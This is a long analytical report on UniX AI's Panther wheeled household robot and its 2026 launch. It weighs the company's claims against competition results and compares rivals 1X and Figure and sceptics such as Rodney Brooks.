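# The UniX AI Panther household robot and its launch in 2026

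## The company, the robot and the launch

Panther is a robot for household and service work made by UniX AI, a company based in Suzhou, China. It has a head, a torso and two arms, stands about 1.6 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms. It moves on four wheels, while many of its rivals walk. UniX AI introduced the robot in February 2026. In April it announced that global deliveries had begun and said Panther was the first mass-produced humanoid robot to work in real homes. Most news coverage of Panther since then is based on the company's own releases, videos and interviews.

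### Some terms

Most people use "humanoid robot" to mean a robot with a head, a torso and two arms arranged roughly like a person's. Makers apply the term to machines on wheels as well as machines on legs. Fengyu (Fred) Yang, the founder and chief executive of UniX AI, defines it more broadly. Yang told CGTN Europe, the European service of a Chinese state broadcaster, that any robot that works like a human is humanoid. Panther is a wheeled dual-arm robot, with two arms on an upper body carried by a wheeled base.

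A robot performs a task autonomously if nobody controls it during the task. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely for the whole task or just the difficult parts, and this can look identical to autonomous operation on video.

In imitation learning, a person performs a task, often by steering the robot through it, and the software learns from the recordings to produce the movement without help. UniX AI had to do this quickly at the World Humanoid Robot Games, a competition in August 2025, where one task was to close a door. The company had trained its robots on doors 75 to 80 centimetres wide, but the door at the venue was a metre wide, and the robots' two-armed method of closing it no longer worked. That night the team recorded new demonstrations with virtual-reality equipment and retrained the skill, and the robot succeeded the next morning. Yang described the episode in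 an interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English as *Hotels may be the first stop for humanoid robots*.

Yang says that UniFlex, the company's training software, needs five to ten demonstrations for a new task. It splits each one into key points and the paths between them, so that a robot can repeat the movement on a door whose handle has a slightly different shape or position. The repair took only one night, but the robots had failed at a skill they already had because the door was about twenty centimetres larger.

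### UniX AI and its founder

Yang founded the company, called Youliqi in Chinese, in April 2024, according to an interview transcribed in FindTube's *AI robots could outgrow smartphones, says UniX AI CEO*. Some Chinese reports place the company in Shanghai, but its own releases place it in Suzhou. Preqin's investor database profile, *UniX AI*, lists a Shanghai parent company with a wholly owned subsidiary in Suzhou, which would explain the difference.

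Yang was born in 2000, took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Michigan and began a doctorate at Yale. UniX AI's press releases conflict on whether he finished it. On 8 April 2026 UniX AI (2026) wrote that Yang "suspended his doctoral studies" in 2024 to return to China and start the company. Four days later UniX AI (2026) wrote that he "holds a Ph.D. from Yale University". KrASIA had reported in 2025 that Yang paused the degree. Both of the company's statements can be true only if he completed it afterwards, and the second release contains nothing about that. The discrepancy has little bearing on whether Panther works, but it suggests that nobody at UniX AI checks its releases against each other, and those releases are the main evidence for many larger claims.

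Yang researched touch and led the development of UniTouch, a model that links touch signals to images so that software can estimate from a camera picture how an object would feel when gripped. The appeal was partly in avoiding the expense of touch sensors. Yang told 36Kr in 2025 that the company's robots did not yet carry them because a precise sensor for a single finger cost 6,000 to 8,000 yuan (about $840 to $1,120), wore out quickly and made the gripper bulkier. The chief scientist, Wang Hesheng, is a professor of automation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and other members of the core team came from firms such as Huawei and the drone maker DJI, according to *柯力传感投了，优理奇机器人获数千万元融资* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网).

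The company has three lines of robot. Wanda, the first to reach customers in significant numbers, is a wheeled, two-armed robot for hotels, shops, security work and property management. UniX AI says it delivers more than 100 Wandas a month. Martian walks on two legs, and Panther is the newest line.

Wanda robots have at least one result judged by people outside the company. At the 2025 games, they came first and second in the hotel-room event and first in the reception event, according to the company's IFA Berlin exhibitor entry, *UniX AI*, and KrASIA. In the first event, a robot had to collect scattered items from a simulated hotel room as fast as it could. In the second, it had to take a guest's suitcase to a set point. Both events were simplified versions of hotel work, with the tasks announced beforehand. Panther did not compete under that name.

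Investors have funded UniX AI at least three times in 2026. In March the company announced a round of nearly 300 million yuan, a little over $40 million, from backers that included a Guangzhou industrial investment fund. In August the sensor maker Keli Sensing added tens of millions of yuan, with the stated aim of speeding up production of humanoid robots. The largest round, on 9 November, was 500 million yuan, and its new investors included the property group Greenland, according to 新浪网's *优理奇机器人（UniX AI）完成5亿元Pre-A轮融资* (2026), a report on the portal Sina.

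The iFeng report called the March round Series A, but the November round was called Pre-A, which normally comes earlier. Keli Sensing was also listed among the new investors in November, three months after its own announcement. Some of the 500 million yuan may therefore be money that UniX AI had already announced, so adding up the three figures could count some money twice.

### From Wanda to Panther

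The machine that became Panther seems to have first appeared in public under another name. At the games in August 2025, UniX AI also showed a third-generation Wanda. Yang told 36Kr that this robot was purely for work, looked less human than its predecessor, and had omnidirectional wheels, a higher load capacity and better control of its height. It was experimental and newly assembled, and the team had not fully tested its software. Panther also has omnidirectional wheels and a body that moves up and down, and UniX AI calls it "third-generation" too. The two robots are at least closely related, though the company describes Panther as a development of Wanda 2.0.

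In January 2026, before Panther had its name, the company was still mainly promoting Wanda. For CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, UniX AI (2026) promised a stand with three zones. Wanda 2.0 would mix alcohol-free drinks at a bar, and robots would make beds and sort waste in a mock hotel room. The third zone was a mock household, where robots would make tea, wash dishes and organise clothes.

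Panther followed in February. *UniX AI Launches Panther Series Embodied AI Robots* (2026), from the car-industry trade outlet Gasgoo, covered the introduction and a demonstration video that ranged from kitchen work to a golf swing. It also reported that UniX AI planned to sell the robot first to businesses, in fields such as elderly care and commercial services, and eventually for general home service, once larger production had brought costs down.

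Within about seven weeks the company was presenting Panther as a robot for the home. Around the end of March it released a video of the robot doing chores in a household. Ticong (2026) described the video on 1 April in *China Unveils ‘Panther,’ a Household Robot That Wakes You Up, Makes Breakfast* and credited the website Interesting Engineering with the first report. On 31 March Yang spoke at the Morgan Stanley China Summit, an investors' conference in Shenzhen, while Panther made tea on site. UniX AI called the tea-making "fully autonomous" and reported strong interest among the investors present.

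The 8 April release announced that UniX AI "has unveiled" Panther and begun global deliveries. The robot had already been public for about two months, so the news was the deliveries and the move into homes. The 12 April release added that Panther had completed a "validation" in real households. In a third release, which appeared in mid-April as IPS News' *From Demo to Deployment*, the company said that the validation ended on the day of the Morgan Stanley summit.

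If that date is right, UniX AI announced deliveries at most eight days after testing in homes ended. That left very little time to fix any problems found in the tests, unless the first robots were going somewhere other than homes. The April releases do not name any Panther buyers. In the iFeng report in August, UniX AI said that Panther deliveries were steady and gave a hotel group and the Singapore security firm Certis as examples.

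### The household video

The film that brought Panther to wide attention is titled "Robots Enter Your Home", according to PCWorld's *Another day, another implausible ‘do-it-all’ home robot* (2026). UniX AI's caption in the mid-April release gives the location as Suzhou. No single article lists every chore, but the descriptions are consistent with each other.

Panther begins by opening the curtains to wake its owner and then makes the bed, according to *Wakes You Up and Prepares Your Breakfast*, a short item on the website of the telecoms company Zain. It fries an egg for breakfast, holding a plastic spatula in its gripper. It wipes the countertops and cleans the toilet with a brush. Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you* highlights that it washes its grippers in the sink at the end and dries them on a bath towel. In *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household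 chores*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) also saw the robot start a load of laundry, and tidy and dust a living room. Fox News also lists hanging clothes up to dry among the robot's abilities.

This ordinary morning routine is demanding for a robot because bedding changes shape with every pull, and the robot has to handle an egg at the right moment while keeping hold of a tool. Fox News noted that the robot works through a series of steps, whereas many demonstrations consist of one action. A mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones.

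In its release of 12 April, UniX AI said that Panther had carried out chores in "real, unmodified household environments without staging, scripting or laboratory constraints", including waking users, making beds, preparing breakfast, cleaning the whole home and organising objects. The release does not give the number of homes, the number of attempts at each chore, the number of failures or the time each chore took. The film of successful chores does not show how often the robot succeeds, because failed attempts could have been left out.

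The headline of that release also refers to a "deployment" in homes, but the text describes a validation, which is a test rather than a family's regular use of the robot over many weeks. The company was more modest on LinkedIn, where, as Ticong reported, it gave its near-term focus as "structured, repeatable home tasks where reliability matters most". A robot that adapts to its surroundings, and after that a true daily assistant, would come at later stages. This fits the February plan, in which homes came last, better than the language of the April releases.

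### Who reported the launch

English-language coverage was wide for a two-year-old company. eWeek (Ticong), Fox News, PCWorld, Live Science and the trade magazine R&D World (Rock-Torcivia) all ran pieces. Malayil's launch article for Interesting Engineering, *‘World’s First’ Humanoid Robot For Real Household Chores Launched With 16-Hour Battery*, also appeared on other sites, and its opening closely follows the wording of the 8 April release.

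The writers were mostly open about their sources. Live Science attributed the robot's abilities to a company statement and a "promotional video". Rock-Torcivia wrote that "the company said" the tests were unscripted. PCWorld referred readers to the press release for details and asked how much of the video showed a best case. Ticong wrote that testing was under way in homes and service environments, without naming anyone who had seen it. None of these four articles describes a visit to a home with a Panther or quotes a customer who has one.

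36Kr interviewed Yang at length in 2025, as did CGTN Europe in 2026. The interviews include details that the releases omit, such as the failure with the wide door and the missing touch sensors, but they are still the founder's account of his own company. Half a dozen articles that agree about Panther's household chores carry about as much weight as a single statement from the company, because they rely on its word.

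## UniX AI's case for putting robots in homes now

UniX AI wants buyers to judge a service robot by the work it finishes. In its release of 12 April, it said the rest of the industry builds either robots that look and move like people but perform mainly in laboratories and exhibition halls, or robots for factories and warehouses, where conditions rarely change. The company argues that neither kind can cope with a home, where people and pets get in the way and a robot may have to stop a chore halfway and resume it later. "The real challenge of humanoid robotics has never been making machines look human," Yang said in the release. He sees the challenge as getting them to finish tasks reliably in places that nobody has arranged for them. UniX AI chose wheels over legs for this reason, and on 8 April it wrote that it was not trying to build the "most human-like robot".

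This is a sensible standard, but the company has yet to apply it to Panther in public. Its April releases give no success rates.

### Data from working robots

Yang sends robots out early, while they are still slower than people, mainly to collect data. In the interview published by KrASIA, he said the company had taken the idea from Tesla. The robots record their work for customers, and the company uses the recordings to improve the software. Better robots then win more customers, which leads to more recordings. Yang does not think a laboratory can replace this, because its staff choose the objects and the mess that the robot will face. He also said that the engineers who install the robots can manage the training, so the company does not need an algorithm specialist for each new job.

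Yang considers variety in the data more important than quantity, but he wants a lot of both. He estimates that a company needs tens of thousands of robots in the field to build a robust model. Delivering the first ten thousand would take UniX AI about eight years at its stated rate of just over 100 a month, or ten months at its target of 1,000 a month. His argument is therefore largely a case for growing quickly, and by his estimate the company was far from the necessary scale when it launched Panther.

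The data also help explain why UniX AI makes its own joints, arms and software. Yang told KrASIA that outside suppliers were too slow, and that engineers struggle to find faults in parts whose workings they cannot see. He also said the company could make an entire joint for less than the 1,000 to 2,000 yuan ($140 to $280) that a supplier charged for a harmonic reducer, the compact gear used in many robot joints.

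His third reason was that recordings from one generation of robot may be useless for the next if the hardware changes too much. A company that designs its own parts can limit those changes. UniX AI may have done so, since Wanda's arms have eight degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, the same number as Panther's, according to CCTV+'s *Potential role of humanoid robots in workforce showcased at top tech event* (2026). A Panther might therefore be able to use what a Wanda learned about handling towels, although UniX AI has not published a test of this.

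### Hotels as preparation for homes

Yang calls hotel cleaning a "quasi-consumer" skill. A robot that can tidy a hotel room, make the bed and take out the rubbish has learned movements it will also need in a house. In a hotel, the robot usually works behind a closed door with no guest in the room, so it can be slow and make mistakes without much harm. Hotels also let UniX AI use the cleaning data for training, while factories tend to restrict access for confidentiality.

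Hotel rooms also resemble one another far more than homes do. At CES in January 2026, Yang told CCTV+ that homes were difficult because "different rooms have different layouts", and called hotels "kind of an intermediate step".

The weak point in UniX AI's case is how much of the hotel training will carry over to homes. A robot can practise picking up bottles in an empty hotel room, but it will learn little there about children, pets and interruptions, which UniX AI lists among the difficulties of working in homes. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the rival robot maker Unitree, said in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) that a robot with enough training data can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. The door at the 2025 games was a small example of this problem.

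Yang's best-known figure for the hotel business comes from the same CES interview, in which he said that Wanda could already do "like 50 (percent) to two-thirds" of what a hotel cleaner can do. He did not explain what he was counting. If he meant types of task, a robot could score well by emptying bins and straightening bedding while a person still had to visit every room to clean the bathroom. The saving for a hotel would be much larger if he meant hours of work. Yang did not say that the figure referred to Wanda's speed, and in 2025 he had said only that the robots were slower than staff.

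A hotel that had used Wanda for some months could confirm or refute the estimate with its records of rooms cleaned and staff hours saved. Until one does, the estimate is an informed guess by someone who sells the robots. Yang was fairly open about the robots' limits on the same occasion, and said the exhibition hall's bright lights were making Wanda less precise at pouring tea.

### The 2025 robot games

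The medals from the World Humanoid Robot Games are better evidence, because other people set the tasks and judged them. In its 12 April release, UniX AI said its wins there validated the robots' performance in "real-world complex environments". *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025) sets out simpler conditions. The organising committee (2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会) issued this first set of rules on 7 July and reserved the right to revise it.

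The hotel cleaning event took place on a set five metres square, furnished with a bed, a sofa, a desk and cabinets. The robot had 20 minutes to press down a door handle, enter, put nine pieces of rubbish from the furniture into a bin, leave, close the door and return to its starting point. The rubbish was two empty water bottles, two drinks cans, three balls of paper, a plastic bag and a food box, all in plain view. If the robot failed to get back, none of the rubbish counted.

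Opening and closing the door earned eight points each. Each piece of rubbish was worth six to twelve points, with the plastic bag and the crushed bottle worth the most. Speed mattered much less, as the fastest team gained only five extra points. Judges deducted two or three points whenever a robot knocked over, dropped or damaged something. Each team could let its robot map the room beforehand, make two attempts and choose which one counted.

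Teams could steer their robots by remote control, as long as the operator stayed in a marked area behind an opaque wall. The judges multiplied the score of a fully autonomous run by 1.5, so a remote-controlled robot needed 90 points to tie with an autonomous one that had earned 60. This gave teams a strong incentive to run their robots autonomously, but a gold medal alone does not prove that a team did.

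Qiao (2025), in *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, confirms that UniX AI won the cleaning event. More than 20 teams took part. Yang told Qiao that only a few of them did every task autonomously and that most relied on pre-programmed movements, so some robots could pick up a Coca-Cola can but not a Pepsi can. This suggests that UniX AI's robot was one of the few, but Qiao does not report the winner's score or how the robot was controlled.

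Qiao does not mention the company's other two medals, the silver in cleaning and the gold in reception. The sources for those are the company's own statements, such as its exhibitor entry for IFA Berlin, and KrASIA, which did not say where it got the information. The organisers allowed each team only one robot per event, so first and second place in cleaning must have gone to different teams. It is quite possible that both used UniX AI robots, because a company could enter more than one team and teams could compete with robots they had bought or rented.

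In the reception event, robots delivered empty cabin-sized suitcases to the right hotel rooms, with one case in the first round, three in the second and five in the final. Stickers printed with a door frame represented the rooms. Yang said UniX AI had spent more than a month changing its hardware so that a robot could lift a case onto a luggage trolley and push it, before the organisers dropped that part of the task.

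It is also unclear which robot won the medals. Yang described the second-generation Wanda as the "backup" at the games, which suggests that the experimental third-generation machine, Panther's close relative, did at least some of the competing. If so, the medals are more relevant to Panther than its later name would suggest.

Yang said that the team discovered at the venue that the door was too wide, but the organisers' July rules had specified a one-metre door more than five weeks before the games. UniX AI therefore had advance notice of the problem, but the owner of an ordinary house is unlikely to send the manufacturer the measurements of every door.

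The cleaning result shows that in August 2025 a UniX AI robot was better than its competitors at picking up a known list of rubbish in a small furnished room. That skill is useful in a home, but making breakfast requires much more. Huang Siyuan, a member of a rival team in the hotel events, said those events were most valuable for letting the public see how autonomously and efficiently robots handled everyday tasks (Wang and Dong, 2025, *Beijing games showcase robotics innovation*).

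### Harder tests in 2026

The second games, in August 2026, were much closer to the work UniX AI advertises. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reported that the hotel event had moved into a working Beijing hotel. Robots had 30 minutes to take luggage to a room, restock towels, slippers and water, remove dirty linen and make the bed. The organisers had also increased the reward for autonomy, with a remote-controlled run now earning half the score of an autonomous one.

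Thirty-eight teams took part in the first household event, held in a smart apartment. Robots tidied a living room for up to 75 points, folded clothes for 100, and washed and hung up laundry for 125. During the chores, a voice told the robot to stop, fetch a parcel from outside and then resume its work. If a person stepped in, the judges treated the entire run as remote-controlled. The event was a very fair public test of what UniX AI had said about Panther in April, including its claim that the robot could resume a chore after an interruption.

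A UniX AI team competed in the catering and emergency-response events in 2026, according to a Beijing Daily article republished by the news site 凤凰网 (iFeng). In catering, robots used tongs to put model buns and pastries on a tray, heated them in a microwave and filled a cup with hot water. Sixteen teams entered, and another team, from Beijing, won by completing all three tasks autonomously in the shortest time. The article does not give UniX AI's place in either event. No UniX AI team is among the top five in the medal table reported by 凤凰网, though UniX AI may have won a medal or two and ranked lower.

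Neither Tao nor Xinhua mentions UniX AI in the household event, though they name very few of the teams. The company may not have entered, or it may have done badly, or reasonably well without attracting notice. A win would have been the best independent support so far for its claims about homes, and UniX AI would have had a strong reason to publicise it.

Hu Rongqing, the leader of the UniX AI team, told Beijing Daily that the team used the same robot body in both of its events and adjusted the software to the rules of each. This supports the company's claim that a single machine can do many jobs, but it is less encouraging for the rest of its case, because a household has no set rules for engineers to adjust the software to.

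### How the timetable for homes changed

UniX AI has always said it ultimately wants to put robots in homes. In January Yang called the home "the ultimate goal" because consumers are the largest market, and described hotels as a step toward it. Under the February plan, according to Gasgoo, UniX AI would first test Panther's long-term operation in business settings, then develop products for particular industries with partner companies, and turn to homes last, as costs fell.

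In the headline of its 8 April release, UniX AI said Panther was entering "real household deployment", but in the text it called Panther one of the first humanoids "to move toward" such deployment. The company dropped that qualification in its 12 April release and named wealthy households in the United States, Europe and the Middle East as its intended customers abroad. A few days later, in a release carried by IPS News, it described home services as "the starting point", from which Panther would extend to elderly care, supermarket shelves and security. Two months earlier, the company had planned to enter homes last.

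On a charitable reading, UniX AI brought forward a first test and left the mass market for later. The February plan postponed *general* home service until costs fell, and rich families can afford a robot long before most people can. A few such homes would also give the company the kind of data that Yang values most and that no hotel can supply.

UniX AI may, however, have announced its move into homes before its own plan called for it. The condition it gave in February was lower costs, and neither the 8 April nor the 12 April release reports that costs had fallen. Both releases emphasize investors' interest at the Morgan Stanley summit, and the second says that Panther had drawn new investor attention to household robots. UniX AI therefore had a reason to put homes first in its publicity, even if they did not come first in its business plans. Robots in a few wealthy homes would also add little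 to the tens of thousands of working robots that Yang says he needs.

The critical reading fits the evidence better. When UniX AI gave examples of Panther customers in August, it named a hotel group and a security company, the kinds of buyers the February plan put first. The company may well have placed some robots with families too, but its sales seem to have followed the old timetable more closely than the new one.

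## The case of rival makers: light bodies, legs and open use of human operators

Two of UniX AI's rivals are taking different approaches to household robots. 1X, founded in Norway and now based in Palo Alto, California, designed its NEO robot for private homes. NEO is light, walks on two legs and will at first rely on human operators for help with some chores. Figure, another Californian company, also builds robots with legs, but it is trying to get them to work unaided in unfamiliar homes before it sells any to households.

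### A light, soft body

NEO is slightly taller than Panther and weighs less than half as much. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) gives its height as 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres). 1X's launch statement of October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives its weight as 66 pounds (30 kilograms). A soft polymer lattice covers the body, with a knitted suit over it. Motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, which 1X says makes the robot gentle and "compliant", meaning it gives way when it pushes against a person.

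In a collision at the same speed, an 80-kilogram robot carries about 2.7 times as much energy as a 30-kilogram one. A parent could lift a fallen NEO off a child, which would be much harder with a machine as heavy as Panther.

NEO could still hurt someone. 1X says it can lift more than 68 kilograms, and a machine that strong could trap a hand or drop a heavy pan. It can also fall over more easily than a robot on four wheels, so its low weight partly offsets a risk that its legs create. In its launch statement, 1X calls NEO the safest humanoid on earth but cites no tests.

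1X also gives NEO more elaborate hands than Panther's two-fingered grippers. NEO's hands have 22 degrees of freedom, and by July 2026 they could sense touch, control their force and resist water, according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026). These abilities would help with a wet wine glass, for example. UniX AI's robots still had no touch sensors in 2025. However, Vargas thought NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

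### Legs for homes built for people

Builders design houses for people who can climb stairs, step over a door sill and squeeze between a bed and a wall. If a robot can do the same, its owner does not have to move the furniture or keep the robot on one floor. 1X's earlier robot, Eve, was an industrial machine on wheels, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026), but the company chose legs for its home robot.

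Figure's engineers make a similar choice. A wheeled robot needs enough open floor to drive and turn, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report on Figure's work from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技). To make a bed in a small room, a robot may have to step into a narrow gap and lean across the mattress to straighten the duvet.

Legs are a large advantage in a three-storey house but a much smaller one in a flat with level floors, where a wheeled robot may reach nearly everything it needs to. A legged robot must also keep its balance while it works, which NEO had trouble doing in its best-known press test.

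### How a remote operator does the chores

1X's most distinctive argument is that a customer can have a useful robot before the software is ready. The owner gives NEO a list of chores and a time to do them. NEO should do familiar chores by itself. For any other chore, the owner can book a session with what 1X calls an "Expert", who guides the robot through it.

The expert is a 1X employee working remotely. The operator wears a Quest 3 virtual-reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and sees the home through NEO's cameras while steering its body. 1X has promised some limits on this view. The trade publication The Robot Report wrote that NEO can blur the faces of people it meets and will stay out of "no go" zones in the home. Even with these limits, customers would lose some privacy because an employee would be looking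 into their homes.

1X then uses the recordings from the customer's kitchen to train NEO's neural network by imitation learning, so that a later version can attempt the job alone. In the meantime, the owner gets the chore done and 1X gets examples of real homes, with their odd cupboards and crowded worktops.

Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive of 1X, told Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," as quoted by the technology site DroneXL (2025). DroneXL also reported that anyone buying a NEO for delivery in 2026 would have to accept operators controlling it and seeing inside the home.

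The launch statement is less open. Jang and colleagues describe sessions that owners "can schedule", but never mention that the expert works remotely or sees through the robot's cameras. In one heading, they write that NEO "Operates Autonomously". A buyer who read only the statement could easily expect a more independent robot than the one Børnich described to Stern.

The plan also depends on how quickly the software takes over from human operators. 1X rents NEO for $499 a month. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that would pay an operator for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. 1X did not say in its launch statement how many sessions the price includes, or how many recordings NEO usually needs before it can do a new chore alone.

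The computer scientist Dave Touretzky described the operators as "an interim strategy" until 1X has enough training data (Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list). A commentary in The Robot Report argued instead that 1X should sell remote work as its product. Workers miles away would run robots in homes, hotels and elder-care facilities, and a household would in effect hire a remote maid. The commentary also called homes perhaps the worst possible environment for an early-stage robot. Its proposal makes most sense if full autonomy is still a long way off, because 1X would then need a business that can pay its operators for years.

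### The Wall Street Journal test

Stern tried NEO shortly before its October 2025 launch. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). It also twisted its arm trying to dance the Macarena. DroneXL reported that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher.

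An operator in a headset steered every task in Stern's test, so NEO did none of them by itself. Merritt and Road to VR based their accounts on the same test, and their agreement with Stern therefore adds little evidence. Her account is still stronger evidence than a promotional film because she does not work for 1X.

A person was making the decisions when NEO took five minutes over a few dishes, so the delay must have come largely from the robot's body, the steering equipment or the operator's skill with it, not from software failing to recognise a glass. Autonomous software might be quicker than an awkward headset, but it would still have to use the same arms and legs.

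The test also shows that an early customer could reasonably expect a job done with an operator's help to be slow but completed. That may be good enough for someone who is out at work all day, but it is less useful for someone who wants the table cleared before guests arrive.

1X later introduced its World Model, software meant to let NEO work out how to act in unfamiliar situations, and said that NEO was "starting to learn on its own". The new hands followed. Yet on 25 October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (Computerra) still described NEO as working under the control of an operator in a headset. 1X may have made considerable progress in the year since Stern's test, but repeating that test without an operator would be much better evidence than another announcement.

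### How close NEO is to customers' homes

1X began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000 for early access and promised delivery in 2026. The rental plan, which starts later, has a six-month minimum and would cost at least $2,994. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to expand to other countries from 2027.

In 2026, 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, that can make 10,000 robots in its first year. The company aims to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. If 1X ran the factory at full capacity, it could have tens of thousands of working robots, the number UniX AI's founder considers necessary, well before UniX AI does.

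The first robots off the line went to 1X's research laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", not to customers, according to the company's factory announcement, which the website ohsem.me republished. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the first private customers would receive theirs by the end of the year.

On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and wrote that 1X's chief executive had promised to get it into homes by the end of the year. Some 1X employees were already using rejected NEO heads, without bodies, to control televisions and other equipment at home by voice.

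At the start of November, customers probably had no complete NEOs in their homes, or almost none. 1X may have made its first deliveries since then, but it had only a few weeks left to keep its promise. NEO, the main rival example of a robot that serves households with an operator's help, was still almost entirely a plan more than a year after 1X began selling it.

### Figure's test in thirty homes

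Figure is the better example of what a robot with legs can do without an operator. On 17 September 2026 it published results for Helix 2.5, the software that runs its Figure 03 robot. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, explained on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether the robot could work in unfamiliar places (Adcock, 2026).

The robot had to pick up toys in a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had trained it on all three chores, but in other places and with other objects. The company collected no data in the 30 homes beforehand and did not adjust the software for any of them. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿).

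Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also failed if a person stepped in for safety, 腾讯科技 reported. Some failed trials may therefore have left a room much tidier than before. But a robot with a 56 per cent chance of completing each of three separate chores would finish all three only about 18 per cent of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reasonably concluded that a substantial gap remained between the demonstrations and dependable housework.

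Adcock also posted about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one sequence in which the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half. It missed its first grasp at the last object, changed its angle and tried again. A person handed it the basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, an average of more than 75 seconds each. That is not quick, but it is similar to the two minutes NEO's human operator needed for a shirt.

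Figure trained the Helix 2.5 software first on Index, a large collection of data on how people move and handle objects, and then on data from the three chores. It compared Helix 2.5 with a second model that had the same design and chore data but had not been trained on Index. That model succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. Since Figure kept everything else the same, most of the improvement seems to have come from the data about people.

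This challenges both UniX AI and 1X, whose plans rely on data from robots working for customers. Figure can record people instead, and it says that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure also announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 residential units. If this method keeps working, a company could learn much of what it needs to know about homes before it has any household customers.

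Training may still require robots at work to learn the details of a task. Video of a person's hands does not record what a robot's fingers feel, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes software that uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms. Helix 2.5 also needed robot-specific training for each of its chores, although only half as much as its predecessor.

Some of Figure's peers rejected its interpretation altogether, saying that the model did not really generalise, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园). The test showed that the robot could often repeat three familiar chores in new rooms with new objects, but not that it could take on a fourth. Figure ran the trials itself, though it disclosed the number of attempts and a definition of failure.

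Figure is behind 1X commercially. The investment research firm Sacra, in *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, described Figure as trying to solve the consumer robot problem "before it sells a consumer robot". The September test took place in homes that Figure had rented, so it was not a customer delivery, and there is no household price to compare with NEO's $20,000.

### UniX AI's reply

UniX AI's answer to 1X is that Panther finishes chores without help from a human operator. If Panther can do that routinely, no operator needs to see inside the owner's home, and UniX AI avoids paying operators. A heavier, wheeled robot could then be the better purchase for many homes, even if it can't climb stairs.

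The two companies' methods are more alike than this reply suggests. UniX AI also trains its robots on recordings of people steering them, as it did overnight at the 2025 robot games. It aims to finish this training before the robot starts a chore, whereas 1X is prepared to do some of it afterwards, in the customer's home. UniX AI's approach is more convenient for the customer if the training is good enough. Otherwise, a family whose Panther fails at an unfamiliar task may be worse off than a NEO owner, who can book someone to finish it.

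UniX AI therefore needs to show how often Panther completes a chore in an unfamiliar home with nobody steering it. Figure has published that rate for three chores, and the 56 per cent it reported is low enough that a claim of reliable housework is hard to accept without evidence. UniX AI says its household tests were unscripted, but a person can steer a robot through an unscripted chore, so this does not show that Panther worked on its own.

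## The sceptics' case that household humanoids are not ready

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, that most humanoid makers were collecting the wrong kind of data, though more data may be all Figure needs to improve on 56 per cent. Brooks has worked on robots for decades, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He has a commercial interest in the debate, because his current firm makes wheeled warehouse robots and, he writes, investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over most jobs.

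### Hands that cannot feel

Brooks starts from the makers' promise that a humanoid will do any manual job a person can, without anyone rearranging the workplace. That would require close to human dexterity, which Brooks thinks depends on touch.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

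Brooks also argued that robots lack training data for touch. Software has learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge collections of examples. Engineers already knew how to record sound, images and writing, and how to keep the parts that mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Figure and Tesla were relying on video of people's hands, which leaves touch out. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

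Panther does not need full human dexterity, because it has to do only the chores its owner wants. The lack of touch data is a more direct problem. UniX AI's robots had no touch sensors in 2025, although its founder had worked on software that estimates touch from images. The company trains its robots on recordings of robots steered by people. Brooks thinks this is little better than training on video, since the operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. Better sensors are also hard to buy. Newman (2026) writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

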